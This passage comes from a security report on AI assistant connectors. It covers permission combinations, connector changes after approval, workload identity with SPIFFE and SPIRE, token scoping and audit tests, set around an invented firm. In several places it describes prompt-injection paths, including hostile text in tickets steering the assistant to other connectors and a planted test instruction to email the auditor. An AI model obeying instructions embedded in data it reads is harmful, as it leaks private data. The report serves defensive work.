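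Text from one connector can also lead the assistant to use another, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. An inventory that examined each server separately would have missed that path. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes a case with no malicious server, in which an assistant preparing a summary for executives puts internal salary data into an outgoing message through calls that are authorised individually but not in combination. It also cites tests that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 agent applications.

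Microsoft therefore advises analysing permissions together as well as one at a time. The combination to look for is private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. The firm's ticket connector supplies both the private data and the text from strangers, and its mail connector can send the data out. A reviewer who considered each connector alone would have missed this.

### Connectors that change after approval

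An inventory describes a connector on a single day, but the connector's tools, descriptions, inputs and scopes can change later. PromptArmor tracked such changes in the connectors offered in Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and published the results in July, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026).

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed during those roughly six weeks. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Connectors requested 86 new scopes. Twenty-one read-only connectors, 16 in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude, gained tools that can create, edit or delete content. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and its write tools increased from 3 to 10.

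The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across all 2,517 connectors, which works out to one change per connector about every 16 days. But 63% of connectors did not change at all, while Datadog's changed 310 times. The new scopes were also concentrated in a few connectors. Slack's went from 1 scope to 34, Brex's added 16 and Dropbox's added 8, which together would be two-thirds of the total.

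PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. It reports no attack among them, and many reflect ordinary product growth. For example, a file-storage company that adds an upload tool is probably responding to its customers. Similarly, 283 connectors began giving the model general instructions just after ChatGPT introduced a field for them, and PromptArmor says most connectors use the field to help the model work with their tools.

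The count of 2,517 also seems to include connectors that joined during the study, since the two directories listed only 1,442 between them in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. PromptArmor would have watched the newcomers for less than six weeks, so 37% probably understates how many connectors change in a full six weeks. But both directories were growing fast, and connectors may change less often as the products mature.

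Even harmless changes matter for security because they make the approval out of date. A new tool within the existing scopes gives an attacker who steers the assistant more options, but it doesn't help someone who steals the token, because they already had those permissions. A new scope helps both attackers once someone grants it.

### How often to repeat the inventory

If 37% of connectors change in six weeks at a steady rate, each has about a 7% chance of changing in a given week and a 63% chance over a quarter. An organisation with 20 such connectors would see one or two change each week on average. With quarterly reviews, most connectors would no longer match what was approved by the time of the next review, and a typical change would go unnoticed for about six weeks.

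The firm should therefore compare the tool lists and scopes at least once a week. A program can do this with little extra work, since clients already request the tool definitions, and storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each definition reveals any change. These rates apply to connectors that vendors run, like the firm's ticket connector. The firm controls when it updates the mail and database connectors, so it can run the comparison before each update.

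A full recount, including the search for secrets, takes people's time, so once a quarter is a reasonable starting point. The right interval depends on how quickly secrets build up. At the firm's rate of one secret for every 250 tickets, a support desk that receives 250 tickets a day would add about one secret a day and should search its new tickets continuously.

Sending every change back for approval would overwhelm the people who decide. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw, which suggests that frequent requests get little thought. New approval should be for changes that widen reach or send data somewhere new:

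| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new scope, or a read scope that becomes a write scope | Approve again before granting it |
| A read-only connector's first tool that writes or deletes, or an existing tool that gains this ability | Approve again, and block the tool until then |
| A new network address or outside service that receives data | Approve again |
| A rewritten description or new instructions to the model | Read the text; approve again if it mentions other connectors or asks for more data |
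| A new read-only tool within the existing scopes | Record it and check what data it adds to the assistant's view |
| A new job, owner or group of users | Rewrite the needed set and repeat the subtraction |

The most serious changes are rare enough for people to review carefully. In PromptArmor's data, 21 of 2,517 connectors changed from read-only to write access in about six weeks. At that rate, an organisation with 20 connectors would see one or two such changes a year.

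### A test for one connector

An auditor can check one connector in a few days, using test records so that nothing real changes:

1. Ask the owner for the connector's entry in the inventory. Compare it with the grant shown in the outside system and the tool list the connector returns that day. The scopes and tools should match, and the owner should be able to say what each is for.
2. Create one test record inside the needed set and one outside it. For the firm, these are an open ticket and a closed one. Using the connector's credential without the assistant, try to read, update and delete both. Anything that succeeds outside the needed set must already appear in the inventory as excess reach, with a reason and a date for removing it.
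3. Make a request through the connector as a test user, withdraw that user's permission, and repeat the request without restarting anything. It should fail. If it succeeds, the connector is relying on an old decision or on a shared account.
4. Read a random sample of the records the credential can open and look for passwords and keys. If one ticket in 250 contains a secret, a sample of 750 has a 95% chance of including at least one.
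5. Put a harmless instruction in a test ticket, such as a request to email the auditor, and ask the assistant to summarise the ticket. If the email arrives, there is a path from the ticket connector to the mail connector. If it doesn't, the path may still exist, because another wording or another attempt might work.

If the organisation runs a connector itself, the auditor can also examine the program. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit that searches a server's Python code for risky abilities, then runs the server in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour. An auditor who finds that a mail connector can run system commands should ask why. Vendors seldom let customers inspect their connectors this way, so the credential test in step 2 matters most for those connectors.

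The firm's ticket connector fails step 2 because its token can read and update the closed ticket. It will keep failing until the firm narrows the token or records a reason for letting it reach the other 49,400 tickets.

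## Giving each connector its own workload identity

A workload identity belongs to a running program, which proves it cryptographically, usually with a credential that expires within hours. This lets other systems check which program is calling them and shortens the time a copied credential works. Narrowing the connector's reach also limits what a thief can do with that credential.

### What a stored key cannot show

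The invented firm's database connector logs in with a password that a developer saved in its settings file. The database checks only whether the password is correct, so it would accept the same password from a backup script, a developer's laptop or a thief's computer, and log the same account name each time.

*Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that fixed keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If the firm's mail connector used the database connector's account, the log wouldn't show which one had changed a record. The firm also couldn't change the password for one without interrupting the other.

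A common improvement is to move the password into a vault, a service that stores secrets and provides them to authorised programs. But the connector then needs a credential for the vault, which also has to be stored somewhere. Engineers call this first secret "secret zero". A workload identity system removes the need for it by having the machine's platform confirm the connector's identity.

MCP now identifies a client by a web address that the client controls, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Many installations of the same application can share one address, so the address does not show which running copy is calling. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes such identifiers as insufficient for workload identity and suggests SPIFFE as a model for stronger ones.

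### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for naming programs and proving those names. SPIRE is the project's software for implementing them. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, according to *AIP* (2026).

A SPIFFE name looks like a web address. The firm's database connector could be named spiffe://firm.example/support/database-connector. Here, firm.example is the trust domain, which covers all the programs whose identities the firm's issuer signs.

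SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but this report calls it a "node agent" to distinguish it from an AI agent. An administrator first registers the connector's name with the server, along with the properties a program must have to receive that name.

The node agent must then prove which machine it is running on. On a virtual machine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), it sends the server an identity document that AWS supplied, and the server validates the document with AWS. On a physical machine, it can use a private key in a security chip. If no platform can confirm the machine's identity, an administrator can install a join token, a shared secret that expires as soon as the node agent uses it.

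After its checks pass, the server gives the node agent its own identity and the registrations for that machine. The node agent creates keys for the registered programs, requests signed certificates for them from the server, and keeps those certificates ready.

Workload attestation happens when the connector calls the node agent to request its identity. The call goes through a local socket, a channel inside the machine, and needs no password. The node agent identifies the calling process through the operating system, then looks up the process's properties and compares them with the registrations. *AI Identity* (2026) lists the properties SPIRE can check, including the user account, the service account in Kubernetes (software that runs packaged programs across many machines) and the digest of the program's container image (a fingerprint of the packaged software). If the properties match, the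 connector receives its certificate and private key.

SPIRE can also issue a signed token for a given audience, the service meant to accept it. Tokens are useful where a proxy between two programs ends the encrypted connection, since a certificate would then identify the proxy. But an ordinary SPIFFE token is a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can present it to the same service until it expires.

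#### Mutual TLS

TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, ordinarily requires only the server to prove its identity, but mutual TLS requires the client to do so too. When the firm's database connector opens a connection, the connector and the database each present a certificate. Each checks that a trusted issuer signed the other's certificate and that the other holds the matching private key, so an attacker who copies a certificate without its key can't use it to impersonate either side.

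Each side must also compare the name in the certificate with the name it expects. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) warns that a certificate from the right issuer shows that the caller belongs to the trust domain but not which workload it is. If the firm's database skipped this comparison, the mail connector could log in with its own valid certificate.

The node agent sends the connector a new certificate before the old one expires, so nobody has to change a password by hand. According to the certificate vendor Evertrust, the connector keeps a channel open to the node agent to receive updates and the public keys it needs to verify other programs.

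#### What the firm trusts instead

The connector no longer starts with a secret, but the firm now has to trust whatever confirms the machine's identity, such as AWS or the security chip, and the operating system's information about each process. An attacker with full control of a machine could impersonate every connector on it, but could not obtain identities registered only for other machines. This is a reason to run important connectors on separate machines.

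The SPIRE server needs the most protection because it holds the signing key and the registrations. Someone who can edit a registration can give an identity to the wrong program without stealing a key. The node agent also must start with a genuine copy of the server's public certificate, or it could connect to an impostor. This copy is not secret, but nobody should be able to replace it.

SPIFFE handles only authentication, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out. The database must still control what the connector may do, and an identity with permission to read every table gives as much access as the old password did. An identity also doesn't stop hostile text from steering a connector, because the calls still come from the genuine program.

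### Exposure over ten days

If a thief copies the database connector's password and nobody notices for ten days, the password works that whole time. A stolen one-hour certificate and its private key would work for at most one hour. Campbell and colleagues recommend lifetimes on the order of hours, and the example token in their draft lasts one hour.

The saving depends on the thief leaving. An attacker who remains inside the running connector keeps receiving new certificates, just as the connector does. Let T be the period before the firm notices, d the time the attacker stays inside, and L the certificate's lifetime. The exposure is then at most:

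exposure = min(T, d + L)

With T at 240 hours and L at one hour, the results are:

| What the attacker does | Exposure with the password | Exposure with one-hour certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the credential and leaves | 240 hours | At most 1 hour |
| Stays inside for two days, until a routine rebuild removes the hostile code | 240 hours | At most 49 hours |
| Stays inside for all ten days | 240 hours | 240 hours |

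In the second row, the firm rebuilds the connector without knowing about the attack. The firm therefore has no reason to change the password, but the certificate expires anyway.

These figures assume that the database closes each connection when its certificate expires. TLS checks the certificate only when the connection opens, so a thief who connects just before it expires could otherwise stay connected for days. If the firm instead limits every connection to an hour, the worst case becomes two hours.

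The firm must also switch off password login. Teams often keep the old password as a backup during the change, and a thief who has it still gets 240 hours of access.

Even one hour may be enough to copy a whole database, so short-lived certificates help much less against a thief who uses a stolen credential immediately than against one who returns every day or finds the credential in an old backup.

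### Managed identities and federation

A connector that runs in a public cloud may not need SPIRE. The large providers offer managed identities. An administrator attaches an identity to a machine or container, and the provider supplies short-lived credentials to the program running there. The provider can do this without a stored secret because it started the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends these services from AWS, Microsoft and Google in place of fixed keys, and notes that the provider's audit trail shows which identity made each request.

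Any program on an ordinary virtual machine can usually request the machine's managed identity. Two connectors on the same machine would therefore share that identity, so the organisation should run them on separate machines or use the provider's service for giving individual containers their own identities.

Federation lets a connector use its workload identity at an outside service. An administrator there first records which issuer to trust and which identity name to accept. When the connector needs access, it presents a signed token from that issuer. The service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, checks the name and audience, and returns its own short-lived access token. The connector never stores a key for the service. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how programs on cloud and container platforms already get outside credentials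 without managing long-lived secrets themselves.

The rule at the outside service has to specify the exact identity. Some issuers serve many customers, and a rule that accepts any token from such an issuer would give those other customers access. The returned access token is often a bearer token too, so its permissions and lifetime still matter.

| Method | When it is the better choice | Main limitation |
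|---|---|---|
| Cloud managed identity | The connector and the systems it calls are in the same cloud | Systems elsewhere accept it only through federation |
| SPIFFE with SPIRE | Connectors run on the organisation's own servers or in several clouds, and call its own services | The organisation has to run the issuer and put a node agent on every machine |
| Federation | The connector calls an outside service that would otherwise require a stored key | The outside service has to support it, and the connector needs an identity from one of the other methods first |

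A small organisation could reasonably object that SPIRE takes too much work to run. *AIP* lists SPIRE's need for dedicated infrastructure among the factors limiting its use for AI agents, although that paper proposes a competing protocol. Two connectors alone would hardly justify the effort at the invented firm. SPIRE would be easier to justify if the firm's other internal services used it too, because they could share the same server. If the firm moved everything to one cloud, managed identities would give it most of the benefit for less work.

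### Standards in late 2026

SPIFFE is an established standard, but the method for using it with OAuth permissions, which most connectors use, is not yet standardized. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the specification for programs to use SPIFFE to prove their identity to an OAuth server is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

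The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is writing more general standards. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven active drafts from the group and no finished standard. The document on current practices was furthest along and had reached consensus in the group. The July architecture draft, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, which would include a connector.

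Campbell and colleagues' draft on credentials, updated on 30 October, defines a certificate and a token. Unlike SPIFFE's ordinary token, the new one contains a public key, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key. According to the draft, SPIFFE's existing certificates are fully compatible with the proposed ones, while SPIFFE's version of the new token is still in beta. An organisation can therefore adopt SPIFFE certificates now with little risk of having to replace them, but should wait before depending on the new token.

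For AI agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the existing WIMSE and OAuth standards instead of inventing new protocols. *AIP* criticized an early version for leaving part of its authorization section as "TODO Security". The WIMSE group has since adopted the work of Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft. As of June, the group had not yet adopted proposals to include attestation evidence in identity tokens.

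NIST is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. The centre wants to build a demonstration with commercially available products and publish a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

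NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for super intelligence where the concept paper had "AI". The centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, but it still has to write a draft project description, so the demonstration is some way off.

NIST has moved faster on tokens, and on 15 September it announced final guidelines on protecting them from misuse (NIST, 2026). Its *Back to the Future* post names SPIFFE and OAuth as standards organisations can already use for agents, so there is no need to wait for the guide.

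### The two test cases

In case A, the thief takes the ticket token from the vendor's storage. The firm's identity system cannot prevent this, because neither the token nor the connector is on the firm's machines. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where a program runs.

The vendor could use workload identity on its own side. If the ticket system required the vendor's connector to prove its workload identity each time it exchanged a refresh token for an access token, a thief with only the copied tokens could use the current access token until it expired, perhaps for an hour, but could not get another. To keep access for ten days, as in case A, the thief would have to stay inside the vendor's systems. The firm cannot impose this arrangement, but it can ask the vendor how its connector authenticates to the ticket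 system and whether the secret it uses is stored beside the tokens.

The firm's own identities do help limit what the thief can do with the 200 secrets in the tickets. If one of them is the old database password, it no longer works once the database accepts only certificates.

In case B, the poisoned mail connector starts on the right machine under the right user account. If the registration requires only those properties, SPIRE gives the hostile code a valid certificate. The firm can prevent this by adding the image's digest to the registration. The altered package has a different digest, so the node agent does not give it a certificate.

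This works only if someone verifies the new version before registering its digest. If the firm's update process registers each new digest automatically, it will register the poisoned package's digest too. The digest also describes the package as it was built, so it won't change if the program downloads hostile code after starting.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter approach that ties an agent's identity to facts such as the signature of its current code, and has services check those facts at every critical operation. This could catch a change made after start-up if the system measures the running code each time, but every service the agent calls would have to do more.

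Separate identities limit the damage in case B even if the hostile code obtains one of them. The hostile code still has the mail token, but the database accepts only a certificate with the database connector's name, so it refuses the mail connector's certificate. Under the old arrangement, the hostile code could have logged in to the database with a password found in a shared settings file.

### Failures in operation

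#### Expired certificates

The most common failure will probably be an ordinary SPIRE outage. If one-hour certificates renew after 30 minutes, the connectors can keep working through an outage of up to half an hour. After an hour, every certificate has expired and calls between the firm's services fail. Four-hour certificates that renew after two hours would raise the limit to two hours, but a thief could use a stolen copy for up to four. The firm should choose a lifetime longer than the server's usual repair time, and set an alarm for missed renewals rather than for expired certificates.

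A connector can also fail when SPIRE is working correctly. Some programs read their certificate only at start-up, so they stop working when it expires an hour later. Wrong clocks cause similar failures, because one machine may reject a certificate as expired while another still accepts it. After such an outage, staff may be tempted to turn password login back on, which would restore the 240-hour exposure.

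#### Shared identities and broad rules

If an organisation gives several connectors one identity, it recreates the shared-account problem, because nobody can tell from the logs which connector made a call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* advises giving every agent and every class of tool server its own Kubernetes service account, and never using the default one. Campbell and colleagues add that several copies of one program running under the same name are also indistinguishable. That may be acceptable for identical copies, provided the logs record which machine each call came from.

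An overly broad registration has a similar effect. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns that without narrow rules, any program on an approved machine can claim any identity registered for that machine. If the firm ran its mail and database connectors under the same user account and checked only that account, the hostile code in case B could obtain the database connector's certificate. Each registration should require enough properties to match only one program.

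#### A compromised issuer

An attacker who steals the issuer's signing key can create certificates for any name in the trust domain. Limiting certificates to one hour does not help, because the attacker can keep making new ones until every service stops trusting the key. Campbell and colleagues therefore advise considering the lifetime of the issuer's key together with the lifetimes of the certificates it signs.

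SPIRE can use a separate certificate authority above its own server, so the organisation can keep the most important key off that server. The organisation should restrict who can edit registrations and record every edit. Each service should have a fixed list of which issuer may sign for which trust domain. Otherwise, a partner's compromised issuer could create identities in the organisation's name.

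### Checks that the work is done

An auditor can test the connectors that an organisation runs itself. The tests that stop services or replace keys belong in a test environment.

1. Compare the registrations with the connector inventory. Each connector should have its own identity. The invented firm needs four identities, for the assistant, the mail connector, the database connector and the database.
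2. Try to log in to the database with the old password. It should fail, and a search of settings files, images and backups should find no other password that works.
3. Copy a test connector's certificate and key to another machine and open a connection. This may work at first. Once the certificate expires, new connections should fail and the open one should close.
4. Ask the node agent for an identity while running as the mail connector. It should return only the mail connector's identity, and the database should refuse that certificate.
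5. Make a harmless change to a connector's code, build it and start it in the usual place without registering the new digest. It should receive no identity.
6. Run a connector through at least two renewals without restarting it, then stop the SPIRE server. Staff should receive an alarm while the certificates are still valid.
7. Replace the issuer's signing key and time how long it takes until every service rejects certificates signed with the old one. A thief with that key could go on creating identities for at least as long.

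## Limiting what a connector's tokens allow

A workload identity shows which connector is calling, but not which user it is acting for or on what task. The system that holds the data needs all three, and a single token often fails to separate them. If the invented firm's database connector reads every customer record with its own token, the database can't distinguish a support worker's request from that of a colleague who has no right to the record. If the connector presents the worker's token instead, the database's log shows the worker but not the connector.

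### Recording both the connector and the user

Token exchange lets a connector trade the token it received for a new one made for the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the next service can't tell that a connector is involved. With delegation, it names both the user and the connector acting for them. Connectors should use delegation, because investigators will later need to know which program made each change.

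Suppose worker 27 asks the assistant for the delivery address of customer 8841:

1. The assistant calls the database connector with a token issued for that connector.
2. The connector checks the token and sends it to the firm's authorization server. It proves its own identity, for example with its SPIFFE certificate, and names the service and scope it wants.
3. The authorization server checks that this connector may act for this worker, then issues a new token.
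4. The connector presents the new token to the database.

| Field | Token before the exchange | Token after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| sub (the user) | Worker 27 | Worker 27 |
| client_id (the program that obtained the token) | Support assistant | Database connector |
| act (the program acting for the user) | Absent | Database connector |
| aud (the service that may accept the token) | Database connector | Customer database |
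| scope | Read and update customers | Read customers |
| authorization_details (the task) | Absent | Customer 8841 only |
| exp (expiry) | 60 minutes after issue | 5 minutes after issue |
| cnf (the key the holder must prove it has) | Assistant's key | Database connector's key |

Many databases can't check such a token, so the firm may need to put a small program in front of the database to check it. The customer number should come from the ticket the worker has open. If the model supplied it, hostile text could cause the model to supply another customer's number.

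Jones and colleagues warn that without the proof of identity in step 2, anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others. They also note that an exchange leaves the original token valid and does not link it to the new one, so revoking the original may not stop the new one. New tokens should therefore expire quickly, like the one in their example, which lasts a minute.

The firm can set this up now for its own database because it controls every part. It is harder between companies because, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, existing standards don't define one consistent way to record who is acting for whom. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project lists token exchange among the methods it will work on for agent identity, so MCP connectors from different vendors may not handle delegation in the same way yet.

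### Why a connector should not pass on the user's token

Forwarding the worker's token is simpler than exchanging it, but it lets every connector that receives the token use it elsewhere. In case B, hostile code controls the mail connector. If all three connectors accepted the same token, the code could take it from an ordinary mail request and use it to impersonate the worker to the database connector.

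A forwarded token also weakens the connector's own checks. If the ticket system accepts the token that the assistant sends to the ticket connector, anyone who steals that token from the assistant can call the ticket system directly and bypass any limits the connector places on its tools.

Naming an audience in each token prevents both problems, provided that each service rejects tokens made for another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the client to name the intended connector when it requests a token, and the connector to check the audience when it receives one. But according to MCP, this protection depends on the authorization server supporting audiences. Old connectors may also fail to check the audience. MCP launched without any authorization rules, adopted OAuth in March 2025 and added the audience requirement that June (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication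 rules four times*).

An audience limit does nothing in case A, because the thief uses the ticket token at the ticket system, where it is supposed to work.

### Scopes that grow

Narrow scopes limit what a thief can do with a token at the service it was issued for. A token that can only read tickets cannot be used to change them, however long it stays valid.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a client start with few permissions and use step-up authorization to ask the user for more when a call needs them. The client requests the missing scopes along with all those it requested before, so that earlier tasks keep working.

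Permissions build up over time, so a worker who deletes one ticket in January may still have a token in June that can delete tickets. The firm should give rare, harmful operations a separate grant that expires after the task. It should also check that each connector states the scopes it needs, because a client without this guidance requests every scope the connector advertises.

### Short lives and rotated refresh tokens

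Access tokens typically last 15 minutes to an hour, according to Arcade, but that doesn't stop a thief who can redeem the refresh token.

With rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token at each renewal and cancels the old one. If someone later presents the old token, two parties must have had it. The server can't determine which one stole it, so it also cancels the current refresh token, and the user has to approve the connector again.

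In case A, suppose the real ticket connector renews its access token every hour. The thief redeems the stolen refresh token first and receives a new one. Within an hour, the connector presents the old refresh token, which the thief has already used, and the server cancels the grant. The thief's last access token may work for up to another hour, so the theft lasts about two hours at most instead of ten days.

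This works only if the real connector keeps renewing its tokens. If nobody is using the connector, the thief can keep renewing without a conflict. A thief who still has access to the vendor's storage can also copy each new token as it arrives and present only current ones.

Rotation can also cause false alarms. If a network fault drops the reply containing the new refresh token, the connector will try the old one again and lock itself out. Some authorization servers avoid this by accepting the old token for a short grace period, but a thief can also use the old token during that period.

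### Tokens bound to a key

A key-bound token, unlike a bearer token, works only for a caller that can prove it holds a particular private key. The token can, for example, contain the fingerprint of the connector's certificate, so that the service accepts the token only over a mutual TLS connection made with that certificate.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) also ties a token to a key held by the connector, but does not need client certificates. The connector signs a proof for each request, containing the web address and the type of request, and the service checks the signature against the key named in the token. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes it as protection against unexpected token leaks and still requires an encrypted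 connection.

The private key has to be stored where the thief can't copy it. If the vendor in case A kept the key in the same database as the token, the thief would take both. A hardware security module can sign proofs without releasing the key. An attacker inside the vendor's systems could still request signatures from the module, but only until the vendor removed the attacker.

### Checking every call

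A token records a decision the authorization server made when it issued the token. If a worker leaves the firm ten minutes later, a one-hour token will still work for another 50 minutes unless the connector checks the worker's current permissions. On each call, the connector should check that the token is valid and was issued for that connector, that its scope covers the operation, and that the user may still perform the operation on the requested record.

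The check takes little time. If it took 10 milliseconds, it would add a total of 200 seconds a day across the firm's 20,000 daily calls. Dhamsania also recommends that connectors fetch their own credentials when a call arrives instead of at start-up, so that a withdrawn credential doesn't stay in memory.

#### How often connectors confuse their callers

Many connectors omit these checks. Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 MCP servers for what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server gets permission through one caller and then lets other callers use it. An attacker who can send the server a request doesn't need to steal a token.

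The researchers took 2,421 Python and 3,716 JavaScript or TypeScript projects from two public collections. Their program found each tool's starting point in the code and traced the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running commands or reading files. It looked for an authorization check on each path. If a check's effect was unclear, the program ran the server and tried the tool.

It flagged 2,846 servers, the 46.4% already mentioned. Some had more than one fault:

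| Fault | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result saved and reused | 242 |
| Checks while running, but partial or dependent on shared memory | 1,639 |

One of the Slack connectors logged in at start-up with a powerful token and then used it for every caller. Among popular servers, those with over 1,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), the program classified 23 as secure and 43 as vulnerable.

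The true rate could be higher or lower than 46.4%. The study's results list 2,846 of the 6,137 servers as vulnerable and 2,554 as secure, so the other 737 seem to have no classification. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 53%. But the program missed some real checks, which would make secure servers look vulnerable.

The study also examined published code, mostly from little-known projects, rather than working installations. A server without checks is much less dangerous if only one program on one machine can reach it. The figures therefore suggest that an organisation should test any public connector it installs, but they don't show how many connectors outsiders could exploit.

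Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers, not MCP, but MCP is partly responsible because a server with no authorization check still complies with the protocol. Their suggested fix ties permission to a session created in the opening handshake, which MCP removed in July 2026. Under the current version, a connector should identify the caller from the token in each request.

### What MCP requires in December 2026

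The July 2026 version is still current, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra expect the next on 30 March 2027. Its authorization rules cover connectors that communicate over HTTP:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Sending the token | Required with every request, once authorization is in use |
| Audience | The client must name the connector, and the connector must reject tokens meant for others |
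| Scopes | The connector should state what a call needs, and the client should ask for no more than it needs |
| Access token lifetime | Short lifetimes recommended, with no figure |
| Refresh tokens | Rotation required for public clients, such as desktop programs that can't keep a secret |
| Key binding and revocation | No specific rules |

Most of the NSA's criticism of the token rules in the November 2025 version still applies, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new rules on token lifetime, revocation or key binding. It doesn't list refresh-token rotation as new either, which suggests that the November 2025 version already required it and that the NSA was too sweeping when it wrote that the core specification required no management of tokens over their lifetime.

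The July revision improved how clients deal with authorization servers. An attacker who runs an authorization server might trick a client into sending it a login code from a legitimate server. Clients must now compare the issuer's name, when the reply includes it, with the one they expected. They also must not reuse their own credentials at a different authorization server. These rules make it harder to obtain a token by deception, but they don't limit what someone can do with a stolen token.

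MCP's rules also don't set the scopes or lifetime of the tokens that a connector uses at other systems. In case A, the thief takes the connector's token for the ticket system. That system's authorization server sets the token's scopes and lifetime, so a vendor can follow MCP exactly and still store a ticket-system token that never expires.

### Case A with a limited token

With the ticket token restricted to the 600 open tickets, the thief could find only two or three of the 200 secrets at any one time, as calculated earlier. If the firm received 100 new tickets a day, a thief who kept access for ten days could read another 1,000 tickets and would find about six secrets in all. Limiting how long the thief has access as well would keep the total close to two or three.

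| Limits on the ticket token | Tickets readable at one moment | How long the thief has access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 10 days |
| Open tickets only | 600 | 10 days |
| One-hour access tokens and rotation | 50,000 | About 2 hours at most |
| Open tickets only, one-hour access tokens and rotation | 600 | About 2 hours at most |
| Bound to a key the thief did not copy | None | None |

If the firm can get only one of the first two limits, it should choose the restriction to open tickets, because two hours is more than enough time for a thief to copy all 50,000 tickets with five queries. A short lifetime helps more against tampering than against copying, since it gives the thief less time to change records.

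### What the limits cost

The ticket system may not allow a token to be restricted to open tickets, because OAuth scopes usually name an operation, such as reading tickets, and many services offer nothing narrower. The firm can often get the same result by creating a separate account with access to only the open queue and granting the connector access through that account. Someone then has to update the account's permissions as queues and teams change.

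Narrow scopes mean more consent prompts, which makes careless approval more likely. The connector can reduce the number of prompts by requesting all the scopes a task needs at once. Short-lived tokens mean more sign-ins if the client has no refresh token. With 15-minute tokens, a worker would then have to sign in 32 times in an eight-hour shift.

Long-running tasks are the hardest to accommodate. Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledge that MCP authorization is built around a person approving access in a browser. A job that needs a new scope overnight stops until someone approves it. Exchanged tokens usually come without a refresh token, so a job that starts with an exchanged token may lose access before it finishes.

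It is better to give a scheduled job its own identity and a narrow grant approved in advance than to give it a permanent key, though organisations are often tempted to use one. The job should request a new token before each step and save its progress, so that if a token is refused, it can resume later instead of leaving half the records changed.

### When a vendor supports none of the limits

If the vendor's connector accepts only a broad, permanent bearer token, the firm can still restrict what the token's account can access. It can also run a gateway, a program that holds the broad token and gives the vendor a narrower one. The gateway would check each request and pass on only those for open tickets. The vendor would never have the token that gives access to all 50,000 tickets, but the firm would have to protect the gateway. Removing the 200 secrets from the tickets would help either way.

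The firm should refuse the connector if its token would expose records that the job doesn't need and the firm can neither restrict the account nor use a gateway. It should also refuse if only the vendor can revoke the token, because it would have to wait for the vendor during a theft. A vendor's promise to add these limits doesn't protect the tokens it already stores.

If the firm refused the ticket connector, workers would have to update tickets by hand. At 300 writes a day and one minute each, this would take five hours a day. The firm can weigh this extra work against the exposure of all its tickets, and may decide to pay for the gateway.

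### A replay test

The test involves copying a token as a thief would. It requires a test account, two test tickets (one open, one closed) and a second computer that has none of the connector's keys. If a vendor runs the connector, it must supply the test tokens or carry out the test while the firm watches.

1. Read the open ticket through the connector, copy the access token, and repeat the request from the second computer. The ticket system should refuse a key-bound token. If the request succeeds, it is a bearer token and the remaining limits matter more.
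2. If the connector uses DPoP, copy a signed proof along with the token and use both to request a different ticket. The ticket system should refuse, because the proof names another address.
3. Try to read the closed ticket with the token, from the connector's own machine if the token is key-bound. This should fail.
4. Present the token that the assistant sends to the ticket connector to the database connector instead. It should reject the token because of its audience.
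5. Copy the refresh token, let the connector renew once, and then try to redeem the copy with the connector's own client credentials. The authorization server should refuse the copy and cancel the grant, so the connector's next renewal should fail too and alert staff.
6. Approve the connector again, copy the new access token and stop all renewals. Repeat the request in step 1 every minute, again from the connector's machine if the token is key-bound, and note when it first fails. That time should match the lifetime the vendor states. If the token still works the next day, the firm should assume that a thief could use it for all ten days of case A.

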